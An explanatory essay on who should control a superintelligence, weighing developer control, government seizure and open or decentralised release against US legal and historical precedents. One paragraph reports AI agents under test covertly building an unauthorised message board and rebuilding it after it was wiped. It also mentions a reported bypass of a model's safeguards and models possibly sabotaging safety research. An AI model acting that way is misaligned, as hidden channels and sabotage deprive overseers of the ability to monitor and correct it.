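# Who should control a superintelligence: government seizure, developer control and decentralised release

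## What it means to control a frontier AI system

A superintelligence is an AI system much more capable than the best people at nearly all intellectual work. Nobody had built one by early December 2026, but several companies are trying to, and writers on AI have argued since the early 2000s about who should control one. Most of their answers fall into three groups. In the first, the company that trains the system (its developer) keeps control. In the second, a government takes control by buying the company, seizing it or attaching conditions to its work. In the third, somebody spreads the system over so many independent computers that neither a company nor a government can take it back.

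Suppose a developer finishes training a model in a data centre rented from a cloud company. Over the next month, the developer's staff find that the model beats human experts in every field they try. They have told no customers. The executives want to keep the model in-house and use it for research. Defence officials want it on a classified network, free of the developer's limits on military use, while trade officials want to bar foreigners from using it. The cloud company has found a way round the model's safeguards and has warned the government. A rival's chief executive argues in public that everyone should have such a system, not just a small group.

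The case is invented, though each claimant has a counterpart in the events of 2026. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported in November that OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT) and Anthropic (the maker of Claude) hold unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, though none that surpasses people in virtually every field. An Anthropic mathematician used one such model to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a problem that had been open for more than 150 years.

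Any of the claimants in the example could get what they ask for and still not control the model, because different people can hold different parts of control. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* points out that the word "nationalisation" lumps together custody of a system, access to it, the authority to release it and the final say over its use. For a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable at a given time, six parts matter: possession of the model's weights, the computers that run it, the staff and their know-how, the power to retrain it, the authority to release it, and the off switch.

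### How developers train, store and serve a model

Model weights are the numbers that a model learns in training. They start out random. The developer's computers feed the model text, measure how badly it predicts what comes next, adjust every weight slightly to reduce the error, and repeat this over trillions of words. Later rounds reward the model for completing tasks and for behaving as the developer wants. The finished model consists of a file of these numbers and a much shorter description of how to combine them (the architecture).

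To serve the model, an operator loads the weights into the memory of a group of specialised chips. Users send requests over a network, the chips use the weights to compute each answer, and the operator sends it back. Because users never receive the weights, the operator can log requests, refuse some of them, or stop answering altogether.

Training a model costs vastly more than running it. RAND (2024), a US research organisation, cited a reported training cost of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4, against less than half a cent to generate a thousand tokens (a token is about three quarters of a word). At those prices, which are now old, the training cost would have paid for more than 15 trillion tokens of output. Someone who steals the weights avoids the training cost. They need only the model's architecture, which they may be able to infer from the weights, and enough computing power to run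 the model.

Copying a model's weights takes little time or equipment. One trillion weights at one byte each fill 1 terabyte, which fits on an ordinary laptop's drive. A network link that carries 10 gigabits per second moves that terabyte, or 8 trillion bits, in about 13 minutes. Weights often take up less than a byte each. OpenAI stored most of the weights of gpt-oss-120b, a model it published, at 4.25 bits each, so all 116.8 billion fit in a file of about 65 gigabytes. Hugging Face's *Kimi K3* page, the official description of a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, lists 2.8 trillion weights in the same format. They would fill roughly 1.5 terabytes and take about 20 minutes to copy over the same link.

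A copy of an AI system's weights works exactly as well as the original, and the first owner still has theirs. A government that obtains the weights therefore doesn't deprive the owner of them, as it would by occupying a steel mill, until it also finds and deletes the other copies.

Outsiders may still find it hard to get the file. RAND considered the size of frontier models an advantage for defenders, because a terabyte-sized transfer is easier to notice than a small one. Most staff can also work through interfaces that let them use the weights without copying them. The 13-minute figure applies to someone who already has full access, such as one of the developer's engineers, or an official with a court order and the engineers' cooperation.

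### Who holds the other parts

Developers often don't own the computers they use. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had committed to spend more than $100 billion over a decade on Amazon's chips and cloud services, while Amazon sells Claude to its own business customers. A cloud company can therefore notice problems with a model early and act on them. According to the Cairo Review, Amazon reportedly alerted US officials to a possible way around the safeguards of Fable 5, an Anthropic model. The government then restricted access to the model in June 2026. Governments also own computers that can run frontier models. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025), a US nuclear weapons laboratory, announced in August that it was running OpenAI's o3 model on its own supercomputer on a classified network. The government owned that computer, but OpenAI still employed the people who could build o3's successor.

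The staff are the hardest part of a frontier AI system to transfer. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND study by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), contrasts weights, which a developer can keep on a few guarded servers, with the methods behind them, which are spread across code, documents, chat messages and researchers' heads. Some of these methods can be passed on in a brief conversation. The study also cites an estimate that better methods halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. Anyone who takes the weights but loses the staff therefore has a very good model that immediately starts to become outdated. At that pace, a developer with up-to-date methods could match the captured model after two years with an eighth of the computing power.

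Retraining a model to change what it does requires its weights, computers and know-how, though small changes need far less computing and know-how than training from scratch. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) argues that disputes over a supplier's usage limits do not arise once a government holds the weights. This is true of limits set by a contract or the supplier's filters, but less clearly true of refusals trained into the model, because the government has to train them out without damaging the rest of the model. Some control over retraining is also passing to the models. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, quoted the company's share prospectus as saying that its models "increasingly perform our research, including our safety research", and that misbehaviour in that work could introduce flaws into the training of future models. People with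 the formal power to retrain a system may therefore see only part of how the work is done.

Release authority is the power to decide whether, when and to whom a model becomes available. It can be hard to tell who holds this power, even inside one company. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concluded from the prospectus that Anthropic's founders will largely run the company through a special class of share and, together with the employees, can overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate governance body. The Cairo Review found no settled answer after the Fable 5 episode to whether the developer, the cloud host or the government decides on a release, only one that officials and companies had improvised.

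Switching off a frontier AI model requires someone with the authority, information and time to do it, even when the model runs in a few known data centres and the task looks simple. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) points out that an administrative order can, at any time and without notice, withdraw a model that customers reach through a commercial interface. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) calls having the authority, information and time to act institutional control, and separates it from technical control, which is whether anyone can in fact monitor, constrain or stop the system. By its account, the companies build and decide, independent evaluators can look and warn but cannot stop anything, and governments can regulate only within their borders. Technical control also has gaps. The paper describes how AI agents under test at OpenAI in mid-2026 set up an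 unauthorised message board. OpenAI wiped it, and when the tests resumed the agents built another within days.

### Three routes

Under developer control, all six parts stay roughly where they are, with cloud companies holding some of the computers. The argument for this is that the leading laboratories understand their technology better than regulators do, which the Council on Foreign Relations, a US policy institute, concedes. The Council also warns that a laboratory could use a superintelligence to seize power, which is the main argument against developer control.

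The state can take control by degrees. The mildest form is soft nationalisation, in which ownership stays private and the government exerts control through contracts, licences, access and security rules. According to the Cairo Review, the United States is already on this path. In the strongest form, the state owns the company. Porcaro (2026), in *Could the United States Seize Anthropic at a Discount?*, explains the simplest version, in which the government takes all of a company's shares and pays "just compensation", as the US Constitution requires. For a company with 100 million shares at $2 each, that is $200 million. Taking the shares gives the government ownership of the weights and the right to appoint managers, but does not oblige researchers to stay. Supporters of a state role tend to appeal to legitimacy, and some of them run AI companies. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wants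 decisions about slowing AI development to lie with government and democratic processes, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026).

Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, is the best-known corporate advocate of decentralised release. He argues that making superintelligence widely available would guard against rule by a handful of companies and governments. Meta's *The Future is for Everyone* rejects leaving humanity's choices to a superintelligence or to the few specialists in charge of one. The drawback, as Axios notes, is that nobody can monitor, restrict or recall a dangerous capability once it is released.

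### Open weights and decentralised hosting

People who favour decentralisation often run together two arrangements that distribute control very differently.

Open-weight release means publishing the file that contains the model's weights. Anyone can download it, run it on a sufficiently powerful machine, and alter it. An altered copy that someone runs separately is called a fork. Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 this way. Each operator can switch off only their own copy, so the model is, as Just Security puts it, "beyond anyone's power to withdraw".

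Decentralised hosting means running one model across many independently owned computers, with no single operator able to stop it. The model's weights don't have to be public. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (Long, Hewa Koneputugodage and colleagues, 2026) describes a network designed so that no participant ever holds all of them. The network divides the model's chain of layers into stages and spreads these over the participants' machines. A participant could try to collect every stage by repeatedly leaving and rejoining under new names. To make stages collected at different times incompatible, neighbouring stages keep changing their weights together. If one stage ends by multiplying its data by a matrix V and the next begins by multiplying by a matrix U, the two draw a random invertible matrix T and replace V with VT and U with T⁻¹U. The model's output stays the same, because VT · T⁻¹U =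 VU, but a V copied before several such changes no longer fits a U copied after them.

Long and colleagues estimate that, without the changes, an attacker with 1 per cent of the machines in a network of ten stages, with three copies of each, could expect to have the whole model after about 33 steps. With the changes, they put the attacker's chance of success over a million steps at around 1 in 29,000. In their experiments, a change every 30 seconds slowed responses by 3 per cent, and repairing a mismatched set of stages took at least 60 per cent of the data needed to train a model from scratch. The models they tested had at most about a billion weights, while Kimi K3 has over 2,000 times as many.

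Unlike an open-weight release, this kind of network gives nobody the whole model. The network can also charge for access or refuse it, which is why Long and colleagues built it, so whoever writes its rules keeps a good deal of release authority. The model cannot answer if any stage is missing, so all the holders of any one stage could stop it by acting together. A group can also host a published model jointly, but any member can then leave with a complete copy.

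| Part of control | Developer control | State ownership | Open-weight release | Decentralised hosting, weights unpublished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Developer | State | Anyone | Split among hosts |
| Computers | Developer and cloud companies | State, or cloud companies under its orders | Each user's own or rented | Many independent hosts |
| Staff and know-how | Developer | State, if staff stay | Mostly still the developer | Mostly still the developer |
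| Retraining | Developer | State, if staff stay | Anyone with the computers and skill | Whoever the network's rules allow |
| Release authority | Developer | State | Nobody, once published | Whoever writes the network's rules |
| Off switch | Developer or cloud company | State | Each operator, for one copy | No single host |

Every route has to pass three tests: legality, feasibility and safety. Legality is whether existing law allows the move, and at what price. Feasibility is whether the parts of control would end up where the plan puts them, with the model still working and improving. Safety is whether the new arrangement reduces the risk of disaster from misuse, from a few people gaining unchecked power, or from a failure of alignment, in which the system does not reliably pursue its intended aims. A route can do well on one test and badly on another. Publishing the model file, for example,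 may be lawful and takes an afternoon, but the file can't be recalled if the model turns out to be misaligned.

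## How governments took over private industry before AI, 1917 to 1954

The United States government has taken over private companies dozens of times, mostly in wartime, and both supporters and opponents of seizing an AI developer cite these cases. Forever Wars' *How To Expropriate An Artificial Intelligence Oligarchy*, for example, calls for expropriation but accepts that a Supreme Court ruling of 1952 limits what a president can do alone. These are the takeovers that bear most closely on AI:

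| What the government took | Legal power | Period | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Railways | Army appropriations act of 1916 | December 1917 to March 1920 | Returned after running at a loss |
| Telephones and telegraphs | Resolution of Congress, July 1918 | July 1918 to July 1919 | Returned after higher charges, strikes and a loss |
| Montgomery Ward, a retailer, in Chicago | War Labor Disputes Act of 1943 and the president's own powers | April to May 1944 | Returned within two weeks |
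| Montgomery Ward, in nine cities | The same | December 1944 to October 1945 | Returned before the Supreme Court could rule |
| Most steel mills | The president's own powers only | April to June 1952 | Returned after the Supreme Court ruled against the seizure |

### Railways, telephones and radio

By late 1917, war traffic heading for the Atlantic ports had pushed the US railways close to collapse (Janson and Yoo, 2013, *The Wires Go to War*). A 1916 act of Congress let the president take over transport systems in wartime, and Woodrow Wilson used it to take over the railways on 26 December 1917 (National Archives, *Records of the United States Railroad Administration*). The Federal Control Act (U.S. Congress, 1918) later offered each railway up to its average annual operating income for the three years to June 1917, and promised to return the property in roughly the condition in which the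 government had found it. The president could agree a different sum where recent investment had not yet shown up in a railway's earnings.

The government raised railway workers' wages and extended the eight-hour day to all of them. It also raised rates by 28 per cent, but the railways still ran a large deficit. Freight shippers wanted the old system back, while the owners and unions were in no hurry to return to it. Martorelli (2024) calls the 26 months of government control "reasonably successful".

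The telephone takeover left the industry's managers in place. The Post Office was now in charge but had nobody who could run a telephone network, so Postmaster General Albert Burleson told all the companies' staff to keep working under the same managers. He later handed operations to a board made up entirely of industry executives. The government guaranteed the dividend of AT&T, the dominant company, and took on the financial risk. Burleson then raised charges by about $50 million in all, but the Treasury still had to pay the companies about $13 million to cover losses. Operators in New England also went on strike. Burleson had hoped to keep the system permanently, but by mid-1919 consumers, unions and state regulators all wanted him to give it back.

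Janson and Yoo conclude that state operation works best when the technology is stable, the risks are well defined and the service needs little new investment. Frontier AI meets none of these conditions. But one year of wartime inflation is weak evidence for a general rule. An AT&T vice president told Congress that Burleson had not interfered in the company's operations, and that the government lost money because rates rose later than costs. The episode is better evidence about who pays for a takeover than about whether officials can manage a fast-moving technology, because officials barely tried to manage the company.

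Radio is the closest early parallel to a technology spread across many independent operators. In April 1917 the Navy absorbed more than 50 commercial stations and closed the others. It also made amateurs certify that they had lowered their aerials and sealed their equipment. When Congress refused to make this control permanent, the Navy turned to what would now be called soft nationalisation. It approached General Electric about forming a private company, the Radio Corporation of America, whose charter capped foreign shareholdings at 20 per cent.

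### Montgomery Ward

*Remembering the Montgomery Ward Seizure* (Waxman and Weitzman, 2020) reports that the US government seized companies in labour disputes more than four dozen times during the Second World War. Most of these companies made war materials, but Montgomery Ward sold goods by post and through 600 stores. Its chairman, Sewell Avery, refused to renew a union contract or obey the federal labour board, and in April 1944 his Chicago workers went on strike.

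The War Labor Disputes Act let the president seize any "plant, mine, or facility" equipped to produce things the war effort might need. Avery's lawyers argued that a retailer produced nothing. Attorney General Francis Biddle replied that farmers depended on the company, and that it had claimed to be essential to the war when it wanted scarce supplies. He added that even without the statute, the Constitution let the president act to prevent labour disturbances that threatened the war.

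Soldiers carried Avery out of his office on 27 April, and newspapers across the country printed the photograph. About 60 per cent of Americans told Gallup pollsters the seizure was a mistake. It also achieved little, since Avery could still run most of the business by telephone. The government left within two weeks. After another strike that December, President Franklin Roosevelt had the Secretary of War take over company sites from New York to Oregon (*United States v. Montgomery Ward & Co*, 1945). The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois ruled against the government, but an appeal court reversed the decision, holding that "production" included handling and transporting goods. The war ended before the Supreme Court could rule on the case.

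### The steel seizure case

President Harry Truman tried the same thing in 1952 without a statute, as described in the opinions in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, which FindLaw reproduces. Steel companies and their workers had been arguing over a new contract since late 1951. After mediation and then a federal wage board failed to settle the dispute, the union called a national strike for 12:01 a.m. on 9 April. The United States was fighting in Korea, and Truman believed that a stoppage would endanger national defence. A few hours before the deadline, he ordered Commerce Secretary Charles Sawyer to take possession of most of the country's steel mills. Sawyer told the companies' presidents to keep running them on the government's behalf. Truman reported this to Congress the next morning, and Congress took no action.

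The companies sued, and on 30 April a district judge ordered Sawyer to give up the mills. An appeal court suspended that order the same day. The Supreme Court heard the case on 12 May and ruled for the companies on 2 June, by six votes to three. The owners got their mills back, and the union went on strike for 53 days.

Justice Hugo Black, writing for the Court, held that a president's power to issue such an order has to come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution. He found no authority for this order in either. Two statutes allowed seizures under certain conditions, but the government admitted that it had not met them, and it called the procedure in one, the Defense Production Act, "much too cumbersome". NDU Press (2025) presents the case as a limit on that act, but Truman had not relied on it. On the Constitution, Black held that taking property to keep labour disputes from stopping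 production was a job for lawmakers, and that the president's command of the armed forces did not give him that power.

Justice Robert Jackson agreed, but offered a more flexible test, which the Robert H. Jackson Center's *The Three-Part Framework, Jackson's Youngstown Opinion* calls the "gold standard" for analysing executive power. In Jackson's view, a president's power depends on what Congress has done:

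- **Congress has authorised the action.** The president has all his own power plus whatever Congress can delegate. Courts presume that the action is valid, and challengers carry a heavy burden.
- **Congress has neither authorised nor forbidden it.** The president has only his own powers, in a "zone of twilight" where Congress may share authority. Jackson thought that events would matter more here than legal theory.
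- **The action conflicts with what Congress wants.** Presidential power is at its "lowest ebb". The president wins only if the Constitution puts the matter beyond Congress's control.

Jackson placed the steel seizure in the last group. Congress had laid down three procedures for such situations, and Truman had used none of them. In 1947 Congress had also rejected a proposal to let presidents seize plants in emergency strikes. Justice Felix Frankfurter counted at least 16 occasions since 1916 on which Congress had granted seizure powers, always with limits. He found only three earlier seizures comparable to Truman's, all from 1941.

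In his dissent, Chief Justice Fred Vinson pointed out that two of the justices who voted against Truman had taken a broad view of presidential power as attorneys general. One of them, Jackson, answered that he would not let his earlier work as an advocate bind him as a judge.

### An order to seize model weights

Suppose a president orders the Secretary of Defense to copy a developer's weights, occupy the data centre that holds them and stop the developer from running the model.

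If an act of Congress lets the president take frontier models in a declared emergency, an order to take them is probably lawful. The developer could still argue that officials skipped a step the act required, or that the federal government as a whole lacked the power. It could also demand payment.

A seizure under an older statute with general wording would be harder to defend in court. The second statute in the steel case, a section of the Selective Service Act, is still law. It lets the president take over a plant whose owner refuses a compulsory government order. A developer would argue that model weights are a file of numbers, not a plant, much as Avery's lawyers argued that a shop is not a factory. The government could seize the data centre and claim that the file comes with it. NDU Press notes that the Supreme Court has recently been unwilling to find large powers in broad statutory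 language, an approach known as the major questions doctrine. If the judges decided that the statute did not cover weights, the president could not rely on Congress's authority.

With no applicable statute, the two sides would argue about what Congress's silence meant. Government lawyers would say that Congress had never considered model weights, so the president could act in Jackson's zone of twilight. The developer would reply, as Jackson did about steel, that Congress has already legislated on the seizure of private property, and that it let the Defense Production Act's own seizure powers lapse in 1953. The developer has the stronger legal argument, but Jackson expected emergencies to influence such cases.

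If Congress had debated a power to seize AI models and voted it down, the president would have to claim that the Constitution gives him that power anyway. His best argument would be that a superintelligence is closer to a weapon than to a steel mill. Jackson was willing to read the president's military powers very broadly "when turned against the outside world", and Justice Harold Burton distinguished the steel dispute from an imminent invasion or threatened attack. A president who could show that a foreign army was about to steal the weights would have a stronger case than Truman did, but one who was unhappy with a developer's contract terms would be in much the same position as Truman.

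Frankfurter also left open whether a president could order a short seizure that ended automatically unless Congress approved it. This question matters more for model weights than for steel mills, because officials could copy the weights long before any ruling. The steel companies got their mills back after waiting eight weeks for a ruling. A court could order the government to delete its copies of the weights, but the developer could not easily check that it had.

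### What the government would have to pay

The Takings Clause of the Fifth Amendment forbids the government from taking private property "for public use, without just compensation", even when Congress has authorised the seizure. In the steel case, Justice William Douglas reasoned that a seizure is a taking and that only Congress can raise the money to pay for one, so only Congress can authorise a seizure or approve it afterwards.

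Public use is easy to show, especially for national defence, which is a stronger purpose than economic development. In *Kelo v. City of New London* (2005), the Supreme Court let a city take people's homes for a redevelopment that private companies would occupy, because the city expected economic benefits.

Compensation normally means market value, which is what a willing buyer would pay a willing seller. Courts measure what the owner lost rather than what the government gained, and they exclude any price increase caused by the government's own urgent demand. A developer therefore could not use the state's urgent need to claim the full military value of a superintelligence. The 1918 railway formula, which averaged past earnings, would undervalue an AI company whose revenue was growing quickly.

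Taking over a company means paying for the business as well as the equipment. The army took over a laundry in Omaha during the Second World War, and in *Kimball Laundry Co. v. United States* (1949) the Supreme Court made the government pay for the firm's lost customer routes as well as the use of its plant. A government may also have to cover the losses of a seized business while running it. In *United States v. Pewee Coal Co.* (1951), the Court awarded a mine owner compensation for losses caused by a wage increase imposed during federal control.

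**Taking a copy of the weights** is less settled legally, because the developer keeps the original. The nearest guide is *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984), in which the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property and that their value lies in keeping others out. If the government ran its copy on a classified network and showed it to nobody, the developer would mainly lose the government as a customer, and a court might award something like a licence fee. If officials passed the weights to rivals or published them, the loss could approach the model's whole commercial value. Patent law offers another comparison, because during the First World War, as Janson and Yoo describe, Congress limited owners whose patents government contractors had infringed to a claim for money against the United States, so they could not stop the work.

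Regulating how owners use their property often costs the government nothing. In 1942 federal officials ordered gold mines to close so that miners would move to more useful work. The mine owners sued, but in *United States v. Central Eureka Mining Co.* (1958) the Supreme Court refused to compensate them because the government had not taken possession of the mines. Courts usually weigh how much a rule costs the owner, how far it upsets reasonable expectations about the investment, and what kind of government action it is. The government could therefore owe a developer nothing for forbidding it to release its best model, even if the order cost the developer as much as a seizure would.

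These rules push governments towards control without ownership. Governments can also buy shares from a willing seller. Lawfare's *The Legal Bases for Government Stakes in Private Firms* contrasts Truman's seizure with the Trump administration's stakes in companies such as Intel, which agreed to the deals.

### Atomic energy

Advocates of state control over AI often prefer a different precedent, the atomic bomb, where the government built the industry instead of seizing one. The US Army took charge of the bomb programme, the Manhattan Project, in 1942. The project cost about $2 billion. The government owned the main plants and hired contractors to run them. DuPont, a chemical company, built and operated the plutonium works at Hanford in Washington state for its costs plus a fee of one dollar. The University of California ran the weapons laboratory at Los Alamos.

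The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 moved this enterprise from the army to a civilian Atomic Energy Commission and made it a state monopoly. Only the commission could own fissionable material (the uranium and plutonium that sustain a chain reaction) or the plants that made it in quantity. Congress abolished patents on atomic weapons and promised to compensate the patent holders.

The act also created a category of information called restricted data, which covered the design of atomic weapons, the production of fissionable material and its use to generate power. Most government secrets have to be classified by an official, but restricted data is "born secret", meaning that it is secret as soon as it exists, unless the government releases it. On its face, the rule covers a private citizen who works out a bomb design at home. The government tested it in 1979, when it persuaded a judge to stop *The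 Progressive*, a magazine, from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb. It dropped the case about six months later, after others had published similar material, so no higher court decided whether the rule was compatible with free speech.

The full monopoly lasted eight years. By 1954 the government wanted a civilian nuclear power industry and private money to build it. A new Atomic Energy Act let companies own reactors under licence and gave approved staff access to restricted data. The government found it could allow private ownership of reactors as long as it controlled the fuel, which it owned until 1964, and the information, which the secrecy rule still covered.

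A plan for international ownership failed much earlier. In March 1946 a committee that included Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, and David Lilienthal, who later chaired the Atomic Energy Commission, argued that inspectors alone could not stop countries from building bombs in secret. It proposed that an international authority should own or manage every dangerous activity, from uranium mines to plutonium plants. Any national plutonium plant would then be a violation, so inspectors would not have to work out what it was for.

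Bernard Baruch, a financier appointed by Truman, presented a version of this plan to the United Nations in June 1946. He added a provision that no country could veto the punishment of violators. The United States would give up its bombs only after the system of control was working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed before it accepted inspection, and it refused to give up its veto. In December the UN's atomic energy commission endorsed the plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. It went no further, because the Soviet Union could block it in the Security Council. Two governments racing to build a superintelligence could easily reach a similar deadlock, with the leader refusing to give up its advantage before controls were working and its rival refusing inspection until it did.

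### How far the nuclear comparison holds

Some of the nuclear experience carries over to AI. A government can own a dangerous technology while private contractors do the work, and it can relax its ownership in stages. Government ownership does not guarantee secrecy. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave the Soviet Union details of the plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet bomb, tested in August 1949, was nearly a copy of it.

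Stolen weights would be much more useful to a rival than Fuchs's information was. The Soviet Union still had to find uranium, build reactors and separate plutonium, which took years. A thief with a model's weights needs only suitable computers, which many governments and companies already own. The nearest equivalent to plutonium is the supply of advanced chips. Chips are physical, expensive and hard to make, so a government could count and license them. But they also have many ordinary uses, and counting them does not reveal which model they are running. Inspectors can weigh plutonium and check the total against a reactor's records, but they have no similar way to find out how many copies of a file exist.

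Frontier AI also differs from atomic energy in 1946, when almost nobody outside the government owned fissionable material or sold anything made with it. Private companies built frontier AI with private money, researchers published many of the basic methods, and businesses already depend on the products. Under a law modelled on the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, the government would have to take existing property, pay for it, and impose secrecy on a field that thousands of people already understand.

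The pace of AI research makes a government monopoly harder to hold. A plutonium bomb built to the 1945 design would still work today, so a state that had the design and the material could stop its research, whereas a seized AI model would soon be out of date without its researchers. The Army could rely on its scientists partly because the country was at war and no rival employer was doing the same work.

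## Publishing code that a government wants to restrict, from 1991 to model weights

In the early 1990s the US government classed strong encryption software as a munition and required a licence to export it. Programmers published it anyway, and some sued for the right to do so. These disputes are the closest precedent for releasing model weights to keep them out of the state's control, because encryption software, like weights, was a file that anyone could copy, and the government wanted to limit who had it.

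### PGP, 1991 to 1996

Phil Zimmermann, a software engineer, wrote Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a program that encrypts messages so that only someone with the right key can read them. In 1991 the US Senate was considering a bill, S. 266, which urged makers of communications equipment to ensure the government could read encrypted messages. Zimmermann later wrote that the bill led him to give PGP away that year, shortly before the measure failed.

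Somebody posted PGP to USENET, a worldwide network of discussion groups, in June 1991. Zimmermann always said that he had not put it on the internet himself, according to IEEE's *Case Closed on Zimmermann PGP Investigation* (1996). His lawyer, Philip Dubois, said that Zimmermann gave the program to friends as "a political statement". In *Dubois' correspondence* (1995), Dubois complained to a magazine that customs officers had detained and questioned Zimmermann on his return from Europe and promised to do so every time he came back. Zimmermann also faced a grand jury investigation and a possible felony charge.

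On 11 January 1996, federal prosecutor William Keane closed the three-year case without charging anyone or giving a reason. The Irish Times' *Zimmermann case dropped* reports Keane's warning that the law had not changed and that anyone planning to put encryption online should ask the State Department first.

Publishing PGP kept it out of the government's control. People worldwide had copies by 1996, and convicting Zimmermann would not have removed any of them. But no court ruled on whether the posting was lawful. Zimmermann could also say that someone else had posted the program and that he had never meant to export it, but a company whose board votes to publish its weights could not make either claim.

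### Bernstein and Junger

Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, devised an encryption method called Snuffle. He wanted to publish a paper about it, its human-readable source code and instructions in English. The State Department told him that Snuffle was a munition and that he needed a licence for all three. He sued under the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. US courts are especially hostile to prior restraints, which stop people from publishing instead of punishing them afterwards.

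In *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* (1999), the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit agreed with Bernstein by two votes to one. Judge Betty Fletcher compared cryptographers' source code to mathematicians' equations. She rejected the government's argument that it was regulating only what the code made a computer do, holding that speech does not lose its protection because it also has a practical function. The court ruled against the licensing system because it gave officials unlimited discretion. They had 90 days to decide on an application or refer it to the president, who had no deadline, and a rejected applicant could not go to court.

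Fletcher stressed that the ruling was narrow. It did not cover object code, the ones and zeros that a computer runs. The government had not argued that publishing Snuffle would directly and immediately endanger national security, so the court did not decide that question. In his dissent, Judge T.G. Nelson called source code a tool for building an encryption machine and said most people who obtained it wanted to use it rather than discuss it.

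The full Ninth Circuit then agreed to rehear the case and withdrew the opinion, but the dispute ended before the court ruled. The government let Bernstein post his paper and code, according to *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (Rozenshtein, 2024). The opinion has no legal force, though other courts have often cited it.

Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to put encryption programs on his course website. The Commerce Department, which had taken over the licensing, told him that he could export a printed textbook chapter containing such code but might need a licence for the same text in electronic form. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas, but that what the code does still matters when a court weighs the government's reasons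 for restricting it. The court applied a test called intermediate scrutiny, under which national security can outweigh speech if the government shows that the harm is real and that the restriction would materially reduce it. It sent the case back to the lower court without deciding whether national security outweighed speech in Junger's case, because the government had just relaxed its rules.

Neither case settled whether the government may stop someone from publishing dangerous software once it has proved the danger. Publishers have fared worse in later cases. In 2001 another appeal court accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech, but still upheld an order against distributing it. In 2016 the Fifth Circuit refused to let the company Defense Distributed post files for 3D-printing guns while its lawsuit continued. The judges reasoned that, once posted, the files would stay online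 forever even if the company lost. A court asked to allow the release of frontier model weights would face the same problem.

### Published material and the AI Diffusion Rule

US export law was unusually strict about encryption. Under the Export Administration Regulations, the Commerce Department's rules for civilian technology, unclassified software and technology generally fall outside export control once the owner has made them "available to the public without restrictions" on passing them on. Posting a file on a public website counts, whatever the owner's reasons. The government has made exceptions to this rule for some encryption software and certain files for 3D-printing guns, and it could make another for model weights.

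The US government left published weights unrestricted when it first put model weights on its export control list in January 2025. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, covered the most advanced closed models, those trained with at least 10²⁶ operations and whose weights were kept private. Developers needed a licence to send these weights to any country, with exceptions for companies from a short list of allies.

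The rule exempted published weights. *The Open Weight Paradox* quotes the bureau's reason, which was that the benefits of publishing "currently outweigh the risks". ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* explains that the rule also exempted any closed model trained with less computing power than the most advanced published one. If someone had published a model trained with 5 × 10²⁶ operations, every closed model trained with fewer would have been exempt too.

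As a result, a developer might need a licence to send its weights to a single foreign company, but not to post them where anyone in the world could download them. The conditions for approved data centres, reproduced in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), required windowless server rooms and either guards on patrol around the clock or an intrusion alarm, but ended with a clause exempting the "intentional publication of model weights, data, or code".

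Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule. Two days earlier, the bureau announced that it would rescind the rule and told its staff not to enforce it. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* notes that the bureau also promised a replacement.

### Are model weights speech?

Snuffle's source code filled fewer than four printed pages. Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion weights would fill 2.8 billion pages at a thousand to the page, and nobody could learn much by reading them. Rozenshtein argues that the reasoning in *Bernstein* therefore doesn't cover weights. People use source code to explain ideas to each other, whereas weights mainly tell a machine what to do. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* adds that no human writes weights, since training produces them. The article defended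 SB 1047, a California bill that would have restricted the release of models with extremely dangerous capabilities, and argued that such a law would survive even if a court found some expression in the weights. California's governor vetoed the bill in 2024, so no judge ruled on the argument.

On the other side, EFF, the digital rights group that represented Bernstein, argues that code is still speech and that free expression requires access to tools such as language models. Another article in Lawfare goes further and argues that laws aimed at large language models regulate "pure speech". If so, courts would apply strict scrutiny, a test the government usually fails.

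The case against protecting weights as speech looks stronger. Bernstein won with evidence that cryptographers used source code to communicate, and a developer would struggle to show the same for weights. Researchers download weights to study them, but this is weak evidence that weights are speech. Orin Kerr, a law professor whom Rozenshtein quotes, pointed out that the best way to learn how a padlock works is to take one apart, and that this does not make padlocks speech. Better tools for interpreting weights might help a developer's case, though people would still use the weights mostly to run the model.

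Rozenshtein allows for two exceptions. A restriction on weights might violate users' rights if it stopped them from using the model at all. The First Amendment would apply if a developer published weights as a protest, much as Dubois said Zimmermann had shared PGP, but the restriction could still stand if it served an important aim other than silencing the protest and went no further than necessary.

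Even if weights are speech, the government can sometimes block publication in advance if it proves that publication would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country. This standard comes from the 1971 case over the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. The government might meet it for a model that demonstrably helped amateurs make a pandemic virus, but probably not by citing general worries about losing a lead over China.

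Although the law was still unclear in October 2026, Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, urged lawmakers to build speech protections into any licensing system. The *Bernstein* opinion suggests these protections might be a short deadline for officials, quick access to a judge, and a duty on the government to prove its case.

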